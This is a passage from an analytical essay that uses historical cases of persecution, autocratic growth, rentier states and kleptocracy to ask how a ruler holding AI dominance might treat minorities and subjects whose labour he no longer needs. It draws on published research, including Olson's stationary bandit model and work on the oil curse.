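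The Chinese Communist Party officially counts Uyghurs as part of a single Chinese nation, and for decades it gave minority students extra points on the university entrance examination. Teaching detainees Mandarin makes sense only if the government thinks they can change. But loyalty has not reliably protected Uyghurs. Tashpolat Tiyip, a Uyghur geographer and party member who was president of Xinjiang University, disappeared into custody in 2017. The government's pressure on Uyghurs to have fewer children is also hard to explain as an attempt to win converts, though it is consistent with wanting a smaller, more manageable minority.

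The implications for foreigners under Chinese AI dominance depend on which minority one takes as typical. If the government detained one million of Xinjiang's roughly 13 million Turkic Muslims, the same rate applied to all non-Han people in the world would mean more than 500 million detainees. Dividing instead by all 125 million members of China's minorities, most of whom never faced mass detention, lowers the figure to about 55 million. Neither figure is a forecast. The campaign followed a fear of separatism, which a ruler with AI dominance might not share, but he would also have no foreign critics to worry about.

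### When do states exclude, assimilate or kill?

The sociologist Michael Mann argued in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) that murderous ethnic cleansing is mostly modern and grows out of the idea that "the people" who should rule are a single ethnic group. In his account, the danger is greatest when two groups claim the same territory and both have some chance of getting it. The conflict turns into mass killing when the weaker side fights on because it expects foreign help, or when the stronger side thinks it can win at little risk to itself. Leaders seldom begin with a plan to kill everyone, but become more radical after milder measures fail, usually during a war. Heinemann and colleagues describe a similar process in occupied Poland, where the organisers announced a series of "final" resettlement schemes that all failed.

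In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), the political scientist Scott Straus asks why genocide usually doesn't happen even where the known risk factors are present. He compares Rwanda and Sudan, where it did happen, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where it didn't despite armed conflict. He attributes much of the difference to the story that leaders had told since independence about whom the state was for. Rwanda's leaders had defined the nation as its Hutu majority, so in wartime they could treat Tutsi civilians as the enemy. Côte d'Ivoire's first president had spent decades praising dialogue among its many peoples, which made extermination harder to justify later. The comparison suggests that it matters whom rulers count as members of the nation, though five countries can't establish a general law, and a decisive national story is easier to identify once the outcome is known.

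Harris Mylonas puts more weight on foreign policy. According to E-International Relations' review of his book, *The Politics of Nation-Building*, he argues that a state accommodates a minority that an ally supports and assimilates one that has no foreign supporter. If an enemy supports the minority, a state that is content with existing borders assimilates it, while a state that wants to change them excludes it, for example by expulsion or killing. *Cross-National Variation* (Mylonas 2013) tested this theory on the Balkan states after the First World War and found strong support. Group size made no significant difference. Groups with a different language and religion were more likely to be accommodated than assimilated, but those differences did not help predict whether a state would exclude a group rather than assimilate it.

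This theory fits the Soviet deportations of the 1930s fairly well, since most of the victims had relatives in states that Stalin feared. For AI dominance, it makes the fairly hopeful prediction that the ruler would assimilate people instead of expelling or killing them, because no minority would have a powerful foreign supporter and he would have no borders left to change.

But Mylonas studied governments that mainly wanted secure borders, and his prediction fails for rulers with other aims. No state backed Europe's Jews, and the Nazis killed them anyway. Mann's theory is also less reassuring, because AI dominance would make victory as easy as it could be. The three accounts are compatible if threats explain most of what ordinary states do to minorities, and doctrine explains what a few states do when there is no real threat. AI dominance would remove most real threats, so doctrine would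 probably matter more than it did in the Balkans.

### Would persecution matter in a vast future?

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* argues that China's persecution of its minorities, though tragic, would count for little in the long run. Its author makes the case from three premises:

1. The future may contain trillions of people, some of them digital minds running on computers.
2. If the CCP controlled that future, the vast majority would be culturally Han, because the party would assimilate other peoples or give them a small share in space settlement and the creation of digital minds.
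3. The value of a future depends on the welfare of everyone in it, added together.

The arithmetic is sound if the premises hold. If a trillion Han people live good lives and the number of outsiders stays at 7 billion, outsiders would make up 0.7 percent of the total. Their lives would have to be about 140 times as bad as the Han lives are good to cancel out the benefit.

The second premise is the weakest. The Han share of humanity is shrinking, and the UN's 2024 projections show China's population falling to about 630 million by 2100, roughly 6 percent of the world's. A mostly Han future would therefore require the ruler to reserve new population growth for one culture or suppress the others. Since 84 percent of people today are not Han, the future could become mostly Han through persecution, which would affect billions of people before the trillions of future people existed.

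The argument also depends on whether "Han" means a culture or a line of descent. Digital minds could learn Chinese and share Chinese customs, so a ruler who cared about culture could accept them as members. But they have no ancestors, so a strict ethnonationalist might treat them all as outsiders. Outsiders would then make up nearly the whole population, and the argument would support the opposite conclusion.

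Persecution could also grow with the population, unless a secure regime became more tolerant. Even a culturally uniform society produces dissidents and converts to new beliefs. If 1 percent of a trillion people refused to conform, that would be 10 billion people.

The third premise is moral, and the author acknowledges that anyone who values diversity or human rights for their own sake will find the picture considerably worse. By the same reasoning, Generalplan Ost would have been a minor matter if Germany had won and enough contented Germans had later lived in the emptied land. A consistent utilitarian can reply that the murders would still have been a terrible loss, only smaller than the later gains. Many people will take this implication as a reason to reject the premise, especially if they think we owe more to people who already exist than to people who might exist in the future.

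The persecution matters even to someone who accepts all three premises, because how a regime treats people who can't resist is one of the few available signs of how it would treat a powerless world. For China, that evidence points more towards forced assimilation than extermination. This makes a future like Generalplan Ost less likely, but anyone who refused to conform would still have much to fear.

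## What makes some autocracies serve their people's welfare?

A government can persecute a minority while most of its other subjects grow healthier and richer. Whether it would still look after that majority once it had AI dominance depends on why it does so now. Its leaders may care about ordinary people, or they may just need a prosperous country to stay rich and in power.

### A bandit who stays

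The economist Mancur Olson argued that greed alone can make a ruler govern fairly well. His example in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) is Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also used his army against roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to someone else. A *stationary bandit* like Feng does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. He also gains from keeping order and building roads, since he collects a share of the extra output. Olson called this stake in the country's prosperity an *encompassing interest*.

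McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a formal model. The ruler takes a share *t* of the country's output in tax and spends an amount *G* on public goods such as roads, courts and policing. Output, *Y*(*G*), rises with this spending, but by less and less. One more unit of spending raises output by *Y*′(*G*), and the ruler collects *t* × *Y*′(*G*) of that. He therefore keeps spending until his share of the extra output equals its cost:

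*t* × *Y*′(*G*) = 1

A ruler who takes a third of output stops increasing spending when the last unit adds three units to output. The country as a whole would gain from more spending until the last unit added only one.

High taxes discourage work and investment, and above a certain rate, output falls so much that revenue falls too. The ruler therefore sets the rate that raises the most revenue rather than taxing away everything.

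As an invented example, suppose output is 24(1 − *t*)√*G* billion dollars at tax rate *t* and government spending *G*. Revenue is *t* times output and is largest when *t* is one half, so the ruler takes half. Output is then *Y*(*G*) = 12√*G*, and *Y*′(*G*) = 6/√*G*. A secure ruler spends until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of revenue, so ½ × 6/√*G* = 1 and *G* = 9.

If public goods take a year to raise output, and the ruler thinks he has only a one-in-three chance of still being in power by then, his expected return is a third as large. He therefore spends until ⅓ × ½ × 6/√*G* = 1, which gives *G* = 1. The table compares both rulers with a government that taxes at the same rate but counts all the extra output as a benefit, whoever receives it.

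| Who decides | Public goods | Output | Tax revenue | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure ruler | 9 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Ruler with a one-in-three chance of lasting | 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Government that counts all output | 36 | 72 | 36 | 36 |

The two rulers are equally selfish, but the secure ruler's subjects have three times as much income as the other's. That is still only half of what they would have under the third government, which spends all its revenue on public goods.

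A short horizon also makes seizing property profitable. If a factory is worth $100 million and pays $10 million a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last 30 years collects more by taxing it than by seizing it, but one who expects to last five years does better by seizing it. A ruler can promise not to take the factory, but no court can hold him to the promise, so investors must guess how secure he feels. Olson concluded that autocracies will rarely do well economically for more than a generation. He also thought hereditary rule could help, because a king who cares about his heirs has a longer horizon.

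Long rule doesn't reliably have this effect. Mobutu governed Zaire for 32 years, during which income per person fell by more than half. One possible reason is that growth can endanger a ruler by enriching people who might replace him. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) cites the economist James Robinson's argument that property rights and the rule of law tend to conflict with a dictator's hold on power.

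Some rulers also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson recognised that rulers also want military power, prestige and territory, and he thought pursuing these cost their subjects more than building palaces did. But a ruler who wants a large army still needs a productive country to pay for it. Mao was secure in 1959, yet he wrecked his tax base by continuing the Great Leap Forward.

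### Growth under Lee, Park and Deng

Singapore, South Korea and China are the usual examples of autocracies that made their people better off. In Singapore, income per person rose roughly fivefold from independence in 1965 to 1990, when Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister. Infant mortality fell from 26 to about 7 deaths per 1,000 births, and by 1990 nearly nine in ten people lived in government-built flats. Lee's government also detained opponents without trial, one for more than 22 years.

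General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961 and ruled until his intelligence chief shot him in 1979. Income per person grew by about 7 percent a year. The share of South Koreans in absolute poverty fell from about 41 percent in 1965 to 10 percent in 1980. Park's government suppressed trade unions and tortured dissidents, and in 1975 it hanged eight men on fabricated charges within a day of their final appeal.

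China's improvement affected far more people. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million Chinese escaped extreme poverty in the four decades after 1978. The share of the population living on less than $1.90 a day fell from about 88 percent in 1981 to less than 1 percent by 2015.

The Communist Party governed China both before and after Mao's death in 1976. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, calculate that income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year from his death to 2000. Over 24 years, income would grow 1.5-fold at the lower rate and fourfold at the higher rate. Under Deng Xiaoping, the party let families farm their own plots and sell part of the crop, and the grain harvest rose by a third between 1978 and 1984.

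A ruler's treatment of his people can be hard to reduce to a single score. Mao let millions starve in the famine, but he also presided over one of the largest improvements in health on record. Life expectancy rose from about 40 years around 1950 to about 65 by 1980, thanks partly to vaccination and basic rural clinics. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) judge China's progress in health and education to have been less spectacular after Mao than under him.

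Mao purged Deng twice, the second time only months before his own death in September 1976. Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, tried to continue his policies. According to Besley and Kudamatsu, the Politburo, the party's top committee, gradually transferred power from Hua to Deng, until Hua resigned as party chairman in 1981. Some in the party were willing to change course, but they could not do so until Mao died.

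### How much credit do the rulers deserve?

These three countries are unusual. Millemaci and colleagues compared economic growth per person over whole decades from 1960 to 2019. Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in stable democracies and 1.4 percent in stable autocracies, but it varied almost twice as much among the autocracies (a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 among the democracies).

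If growth followed a bell curve within each regime type, it would exceed 6 percent a year in about 9 percent of autocratic decades and 2 percent of democratic ones. But incomes would shrink by more than 2 percent a year in about 16 percent of autocratic decades and less than 1 percent of democratic ones. Most economic miracles would happen under autocracy, even though most autocracies would never have one. Easterly (2011) argues in *Benevolent Autocrats* that when people praise strong leaders, they often confuse the share of miracles that happen under autocracy with the share of autocracies that have miracles.

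A fast-growing country might have grown as fast under another leader, so Jones and Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, which made the change of leader unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death. Growth shifted significantly when autocrats died but not when democratic leaders did. Their estimate implies that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the autocrat.

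On average, though, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader's death. Autocracy let individual leaders do more good or more harm, and these effects roughly cancelled out. A leader's age and time in office also did not predict whether growth would rise or fall. This is weak evidence against Olson's view, although past years in office are a poor measure of how long a ruler expects to last. Other research that Millemaci and colleagues cite supports Olson more, finding that growth slows as autocrats age and that hereditary leaders achieve faster growth when they face few constraints.

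Easterly doubts that individual autocrats explain much of the variation, because growth swings so widely from year to year that some would look brilliant by luck. In Jones and Olken's data, average growth under different autocrats had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. When Easterly simulated growth with no real differences between leaders, he still got 2.9. But in a smaller sample with complete records for every country, the actual standard deviation was 6.5 and the simulated one was 3.5, so he has not shown that leaders are unimportant.

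Identifying which leaders made a difference is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Earlier work by the same economists found that less famous leaders regularly outranked the celebrated "benevolent autocrats", and that the rankings often changed with the source of the growth data. The blog post *against benevolent dictators* (2019) quotes a study that found harmful autocrats more often than chance would predict. The study also found that growth under the apparently successful autocrats was not significantly different from growth before they took power. A good growth record is therefore weak evidence that an autocrat is competent, and even weaker evidence that he is kind.

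### Secure rulers or secure insiders?

Institutions are easier to assess than individual leaders. Besley and Kudamatsu studied 313 democratic and autocratic regimes that had lasted at least five years. They called an autocracy economically successful if its economy grew faster than under 80 percent of these regimes. Thirty-five autocracies met this standard, and 21 of them also passed every further check that applied to them, such as whether the economy grew faster than it had under the country's other regimes.

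They expect good government when insiders can dismiss a bad ruler without losing power themselves, whereas Olson expects it from a ruler who feels secure. If the insiders would fall with the ruler, they have to tolerate his failures. Successful autocracies did change leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. In 1967, Brazil's generals chose a new president against the wishes of the incumbent, whose economic policies had disappointed many officers, and rapid growth followed. Franco's Spain and Park's South Korea were also successful, but neither fits the theory well.

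Later work gives some support to the idea that restraint helps. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2019) found that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years. They adjusted for the recessions that often precede a dictatorship's fall, because the recovery could otherwise look like a benefit of democracy. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, used the same method but separated personalist autocracies from those with working institutions. Between 1961 and 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country about 64 percent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

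Blattman and colleagues found no significant difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies. Personalist regimes did significantly worse, but only under two of the six measures of personalism they tried. These measures often classify the same regime differently, and they differ even on whether Mao's rule was personalist. Where personalist regimes do worse, low private investment, poor public services and conflict may all contribute.

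Civilian autocracies whose insiders can remove the leader, the kind of regime Weeks found least likely to start wars, may therefore also be better for their subjects' incomes. But insiders do not always use this power on the people's behalf. In 1989 China's party elders dismissed the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed using force against pro-democracy protesters in Beijing. The army then killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

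### Does the ruler care, or does he need growth?

Schools, clinics and roads help people, but they also raise output and keep the public content, so providing them is weak evidence of a ruler's motives. In the numerical example above, suppose the insecure ruler valued each dollar left to his subjects at two-thirds of a dollar of his own. If the tax rate stayed at one half, he would spend 9 on public goods, the same amount as the secure and wholly selfish ruler, so an observer who saw only the budget could not tell the two apart.

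Millemaci and colleagues tried to separate benevolence from self-interest statistically. They reasoned that if some autocrats cared unusually much about their people, autocracies should vary widely in health, education and other long-term benefits as well as in growth. They combined six expert ratings into an index of "long-term benevolence" and did not find this wide variation. Democracies scored higher throughout the distribution, and Singapore was the only autocracy among the 20 highest-scoring countries for 2010 to 2019. They conclude that rapid growth under autocracy probably comes from self-interest.

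Three of their six ratings concern how politicians argue in public, such as whether they respect counterarguments. An autocrat who cared about his people but silenced his critics would automatically score badly on these. The ratings for equal access to schooling and health care are fairer, and they too vary about as much among democracies as among autocracies. But Besley and Kudamatsu, who measured life expectancy and primary school enrolment after adjusting for income, found that autocracies varied more than democracies. The statistical evidence that fast-growing autocracies are merely selfish is suggestive at best.

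Choices that set the people's welfare against the ruler's power are more informative. A ruler might allow independent trade unions, publish news that embarrasses him, or accept defeat in an election. Park won only 53 percent of the vote in 1971 and abolished direct presidential elections the next year. Taiwan's Chiang Ching-kuo came closer to putting the people's welfare first when he ended martial law in 1987 and tolerated a new opposition party. But he was under pressure from protesters and the United States, and his party stayed in power until 2000.

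Some of a government's sacrifices benefit it in the long run. In 1986, Singapore's anti-corruption bureau investigated one of Lee Kuan Yew's ministers for bribery. The investigation embarrassed the government but also reassured foreign companies, whose investment it needed.

Deng gave evidence for the self-interested explanation in 1992, when he toured southern China to revive his reforms and told officials that the party could not have survived the crisis of June 1989 without the gains from reform. But he was trying to persuade cautious colleagues, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to work on them. He may also have believed that China would fall into chaos without the party. So a ruler may care about his people even if he clings to power, and he almost certainly does if he risks his power for their sake.

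### The one-child policy

From 1980 through 2015, the Chinese government limited most urban couples to one child. From the mid-1980s it allowed many rural couples a second if the first was a girl. Officials fined families, dismissed parents from their jobs and forced women to have abortions. In 1983, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Many parents wanted a son, and some aborted female fetuses. By the early 2000s, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with the normal 106 or so.

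The one-child policy was part of the same programme as the economic reforms. Deng wanted to quadruple national income by 2000 and set a target for income per person. Preventing a birth raises income per person even if nobody alive becomes richer. A leader who cared about his people might also have thought that smaller families would spare them from poverty, so the target alone doesn't reveal his motive. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, before the policy began, so the government imposed enormous suffering for a further reduction that might have come anyway.

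Neither motive explains well why the policy lasted so long. By the early 1990s Chinese women were having too few children to replace the population, and demographers later warned that the country would have too few workers to support its old people. The limits still continued for more than 20 years. By then a large family-planning bureaucracy depended on them, and local governments were collecting billions of yuan in fines.

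Singapore corrected a smaller mistake much faster. In 1984 Lee's government gave the children of mothers with university degrees priority in school admissions, hoping that educated women would have more babies. Many voters resented this. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points that December, and the government dropped the scheme the next year. The election was far from fair, but it showed the leaders that they had made a mistake and gave them a reason to correct it.

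A ruler with AI dominance would no longer need growth to stay in power, and he might not need his people's labour either. A ruler who cares about them would still want them to live well, but he could impose something like the one-child policy on the whole world, and no voters or rivals could make him stop.

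## How do rulers treat people whose labour they do not need?

A selfish ruler has reason to keep his people healthy and productive as long as his income depends on their work. Oil weakens that reason, because a government can sell it abroad whether or not its people prosper. Oil states are therefore the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI. These states have differed widely in how they treat their people, so such income doesn't by itself determine how a ruler behaves.

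### Income without taxpayers

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its modern meaning, a state that receives large payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments, in a 1970 essay on Iran. As Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy noticed that such a government can expand without taxing its citizens. This makes it more independent of them, and it can use the money to bribe organised groups and suppress dissidents.

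Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, added that only a few people produce the income. In the Arab oil states, at most 2 to 3 percent of the workforce produced and distributed the oil, which supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue. Most other citizens lived by receiving or spending the money, often in undemanding government jobs. His co-editor Giacomo Luciani called these "allocation" states because they mainly hand out money rather than collect it.

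Beblawi thought that citizens who pay almost no tax demand less say in government. The usual comparison is with early modern England, where kings who needed taxes had to bargain with Parliament. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross (2001) quotes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, saw little evidence that taxes had ever led to pressure for democracy in the Middle East, though heavy taxes had led to revolts.

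Iran shows that oil money doesn't make a ruler safe. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut production from almost six million barrels a day to less than two million, and the Shah fled the country in January 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that because he relied on oil revenue, he had never formed an alliance with any independent social class, and so had none to defend him when the protests began.

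### What is left of the incentive to spend?

In the earlier example of McGuire and Olson's model, a secure and selfish ruler took half of output in tax and spent $9 billion on public goods. Suppose he now finds oil worth $100 billion a year. In the strict model, the extra income alone doesn't change his spending on public goods, because the last dollar of the $9 billion still brings in a dollar of tax.

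The ruler's incentive to spend on the public disappears when the people's work loses its value to him. Let *a* be the value of their work as a fraction of what it was before, so that public spending of *G* brings in tax revenue of 6*a*√*G*. The ruler spends until the last dollar brings in one dollar of revenue, which happens when 3*a*/√*G* = 1, or *G* = 9*a*².

| Value of people's work (*a*) | Public goods ($ billion) | Income left to subjects ($ billion) |
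|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If machines reduce the value of people's work by 90 percent, the ruler cuts public goods by 99 percent. He then has only two possible reasons to spend on his subjects: he may fear them, or he may care about them. With these reasons included, he spends until

*t* × *Y*′(*G*) + *r*(*G*) × *V* + *w* × *B*′(*G*) = 1

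The first term is the extra tax revenue. In the second, *r*(*G*) is how much one more dollar of spending reduces his chance of losing power, and *V* is what power is worth to him. In the third, *B*′(*G*) is the benefit one more dollar brings his subjects, and *w* is how much he values a dollar of benefit to them compared with a dollar of his own.

Fear of revolt can also lead a ruler to spend less on his people, because schools and roads can help them organise. In that case *r* is negative. Mobutu is said to have told Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, that building roads had been a mistake because rebels were now driving down them to get him. If a ruler's AI could prevent any revolt, his spending would depend on *w* alone.

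### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Researchers have mostly tested the theory by asking whether oil prevents democracy. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, religion and the country's earlier score. He estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995. But when he controlled for lasting differences between countries, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

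Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011, using data going back to 1800 to study how each country changed as its resource income rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found that eight fitted the theory, 19 became more democratic as resource income rose, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. It pointed out that their country-by-country analysis had no comparison group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries became much more so. Oil also mattered little to governments for most of the period, because foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974, as they took over the industry. From 1940 to 1980,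 countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

The estimated effect is fairly small and depends on the assumed date of the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

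Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the area of certain sedimentary basins, where oil can form, to predict countries' oil production, because governments can influence production but not geology. He estimated that a roughly 70-fold increase in oil production per person lowers a country's democracy score by half a standard deviation and halves tax revenue as a share of the economy. The effect on democracy is no longer statistically significant once he controls for the Muslim share of the population in 1950, but the effect on taxes remains strong.

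Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner think the effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The best-supported part of rentier theory is that oil lets governments tax less. Oil may also help autocrats stay in power, but we can infer little from that about how they treat the people they rule. Cassidy even found that oil raises average income.

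### Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, became a major oil producer in the late 1990s. In 2015 it had a little over a million people, roughly as many as Kuwait had citizens. The table gives UN estimates for 2014 or 2015 and includes Chile because its income per person was about the same as Equatorial Guinea's.

| Country | Income per person | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Years of school a child could expect |
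|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $21,000 | 94 | 9 |
| Chile | $21,000 | 8 | 15 |
| United Arab Emirates | $61,000 | 7 | 13 |
| Kuwait | $84,000 | 9 | 15 |

Kuwait pumped about ten times as much oil as Equatorial Guinea, so it could afford much more. But Chile's figures show that Equatorial Guinea's income was enough to prevent most of those child deaths. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that health and education had each received only 2 or 3 percent of the government's budget in the years with available data. About 80 percent went to large building projects, and senior officials had stakes in some of the companies that won the contracts.

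One reason for the difference is who had power when the oil money arrived. Kuwait's merchants had helped finance its rulers before oil, and in 1938 they forced the ruler to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. When Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim began sharing the oil money in the 1950s, he bought land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Beblawi explains that the sheikh wanted to give them a stake in the new state. Kuwait then gave its citizens free schooling and health care. The ruler also had good reason to want his people's loyalty, because neighbouring Iraq claimed the whole country when Kuwait became independent in 1961.

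In Equatorial Guinea, President Francisco Macías Nguema killed or drove into exile perhaps a third of the population between 1968 and 1979. His nephew Teodoro Obiang then overthrew him and was still president when the oil money came. No strong merchants, parties or unions were left for Obiang to win over, so he could share the money with relatives and security chiefs and ignore almost everyone else.

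Wider evidence also suggests that conditions before oil matter. Cassidy found that oil did the most damage to democracy and taxation in countries whose rulers had faced weak constraints between 1950 and 1965. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries with similar ones that had no oil shock, and found that oil mostly harmed democracy, but not where democracy was already strong. These findings don't explain all of Kuwait's success, because its ruler was an autocrat too. Abdullah al-Salim may have cared more about his people than Obiang did.

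### The line between citizens and migrants

Foreigners make up about 70 percent of Kuwait's residents and almost 90 percent of the UAE's, and they do most of the private-sector work. Under the sponsorship system, a foreigner needs a local sponsor, or *kafil*. Beblawi describes citizens who lent their names to foreign workers in exchange for a share of the workers' earnings. A labourer's sponsor is usually the employer, and employers have often kept labourers' passports and been able to stop them from changing jobs.

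Qatar ended most of its restrictions on changing jobs in 2020 and introduced a minimum wage of about $275 a month, plus food and housing. Bandana Pradhan and her colleagues estimated in 2019 that better protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of the 571 deaths from heart disease among Nepali workers in Qatar between 2009 and 2017. Migrants keep coming because they can earn several times what they would at home.

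Gulf rulers depend much more on migrants' labour than on citizens', yet they treat citizens far better. Being useful protects a worker only if he is hard to replace or free to leave. Citizens have standing with the ruler and some ability to cause trouble, and these have protected them more than usefulness has protected migrants.

Gulf governments usually expel foreigners they don't want. In 1990 Saudi Arabia forced out about 800,000 Yemenis because Yemen's government had not backed the coalition against Iraq. Some governments have been much more brutal towards foreigners trying to enter. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Saudi border guards had killed hundreds of Ethiopian migrants crossing from Yemen, which the Saudi government denied.

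Gulf rulers can also change who counts as a citizen. In 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament for up to four years, and his government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. If a Gulf ruler achieved AI dominance, most of the world's people would start out as foreigners whose labour he didn't need.

### Mobutu and the art of dividing opponents

The term "rentier state" describes a state's source of income, while "kleptocracy" describes its ruler's aims. Kuwait is a rentier state whose rulers have shared a good deal of the income. Mobutu's Zaire was a kleptocracy funded by copper, foreign aid and whatever else he could seize. In 1973 he took about 2,000 foreign-owned businesses and divided many of them among himself and his allies, who sold off the inventory and let many of the firms collapse.

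Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier asked in 2004 how a ruler who does so much damage can survive. In their model, two groups of producers could overthrow him if they acted together. When one group rebels, he can offer to tax it heavily and give the money to the other. If the offer is good enough, the other group stays loyal and the rebellion fails.

Suppose a ruler robs two groups, and each would value his removal at 30. If one group rebels, he can take 20 from it and offer that to the other, which is too little, so the groups unite and overthrow him. With 15 more from copper or foreign aid, he can offer 35, and the second group accepts. The first group can predict this, so it never rebels. The threat of dividing his opponents therefore lets him rob both groups without ever paying the bribe.

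Mobutu applied the same principle to individuals. A court sentenced his former foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason in 1977. Mobutu pardoned him a year later and made him prime minister in 1980. Nguza then went into exile and denounced Mobutu to the US Congress, but later came home and served as Mobutu's ambassador in Washington. An ambitious politician could usually hope to gain more from Mobutu's forgiveness than from a revolt.

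Mobutu's police tortured and killed opponents, but most Zaireans suffered mainly from neglect. He let roads, clinics and schools decay, and people survived by farming and informal trade. The population more than doubled during his rule. Zaire would be a misleading precedent if an AI-dominant ruler took the land and energy people needed to support themselves, because the same neglect could then kill them.

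### When greed needs workers

The worst atrocity that greed caused on the same territory came earlier, when the ruler needed people's labour. King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how he gave private companies control of large areas in the north in 1892, soon after the invention of the pneumatic tyre made rubber valuable. Collecting wild rubber required labour but almost no equipment or training.

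The companies set quotas for villages and enforced them with militias and the colonial army. Their European agents earned more for delivering more rubber. They killed village chiefs who refused to cooperate and replaced them with outsiders. Historians estimate that about 10 million people, half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920, though nobody had counted the population beforehand. Disease killed most of them, and forced labour made the disease worse by displacing people and keeping them from growing food.

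In Olson's theory, a secure ruler should protect the people who produce his income. Leopold had a long-term interest in the Congo, but his agents were paid for that year's rubber and lost nothing when a village died out. Forced labour gave them a reason to hurt people continually, since villagers stopped collecting rubber whenever they felt safe. Lowes and Montero found that people from the former rubber concessions still have less education, less wealth and worse health than people from just outside them.

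A greedy ruler with capable machines would have no use for the quotas and hostages of the Congo's forced labour, but could still kill people who were in the way. In California, settlers mostly wanted the land and its gold, and the Indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870 through disease, hunger and massacres. A ruler who wanted land for power stations and data centres might likewise see the people living there as an obstacle.

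### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply rentier theory to AI. They argue that governments and companies that earn most of their income from AI will no longer depend on people for revenue. In an earlier essay, Drago explains that these governments and companies would then get no return from investments such as educating people for work. They might therefore neglect people much as the worst oil states do, even without wishing to harm them.

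A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two standard examples of good and bad resource management, differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of resources. The dispute over oil and democracy supports that caution. AI also differs from oil because a competitor can reduce the leader's income by building a better or cheaper system, but under AI dominance no competitor would be close enough to do this.

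In other respects the comparison with oil is too optimistic. Oil states still need people in at least three ways:

- **Workers.** The Iranian strikes of 1978 deprived the Shah of most of his oil income within weeks.
- **Protectors.** Kuwait's ruling family owes its return to power in 1991 to an American-led coalition.
- **Buyers.** An oil exporter needs foreign customers, who can refuse to buy or pay less.

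An AI-dominant state might not need its people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, because machines could do the work, defend the territory and produce whatever the ruler wanted. Norway's example is less reassuring in that case, because its institutions arose when the government needed its people for all three. Strong institutions have survived oil wealth, but they have never been tested in a country whose government no longer needed its people at all.

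The change could be greatest in developmental autocracies, because their rulers now depend on their people for growth that AI could supply instead. Those rulers would then face the same choice as Abdullah al-Salim and Obiang, and their record would be a poor guide to which choice they would make.

### Would a sated thief be harmless?

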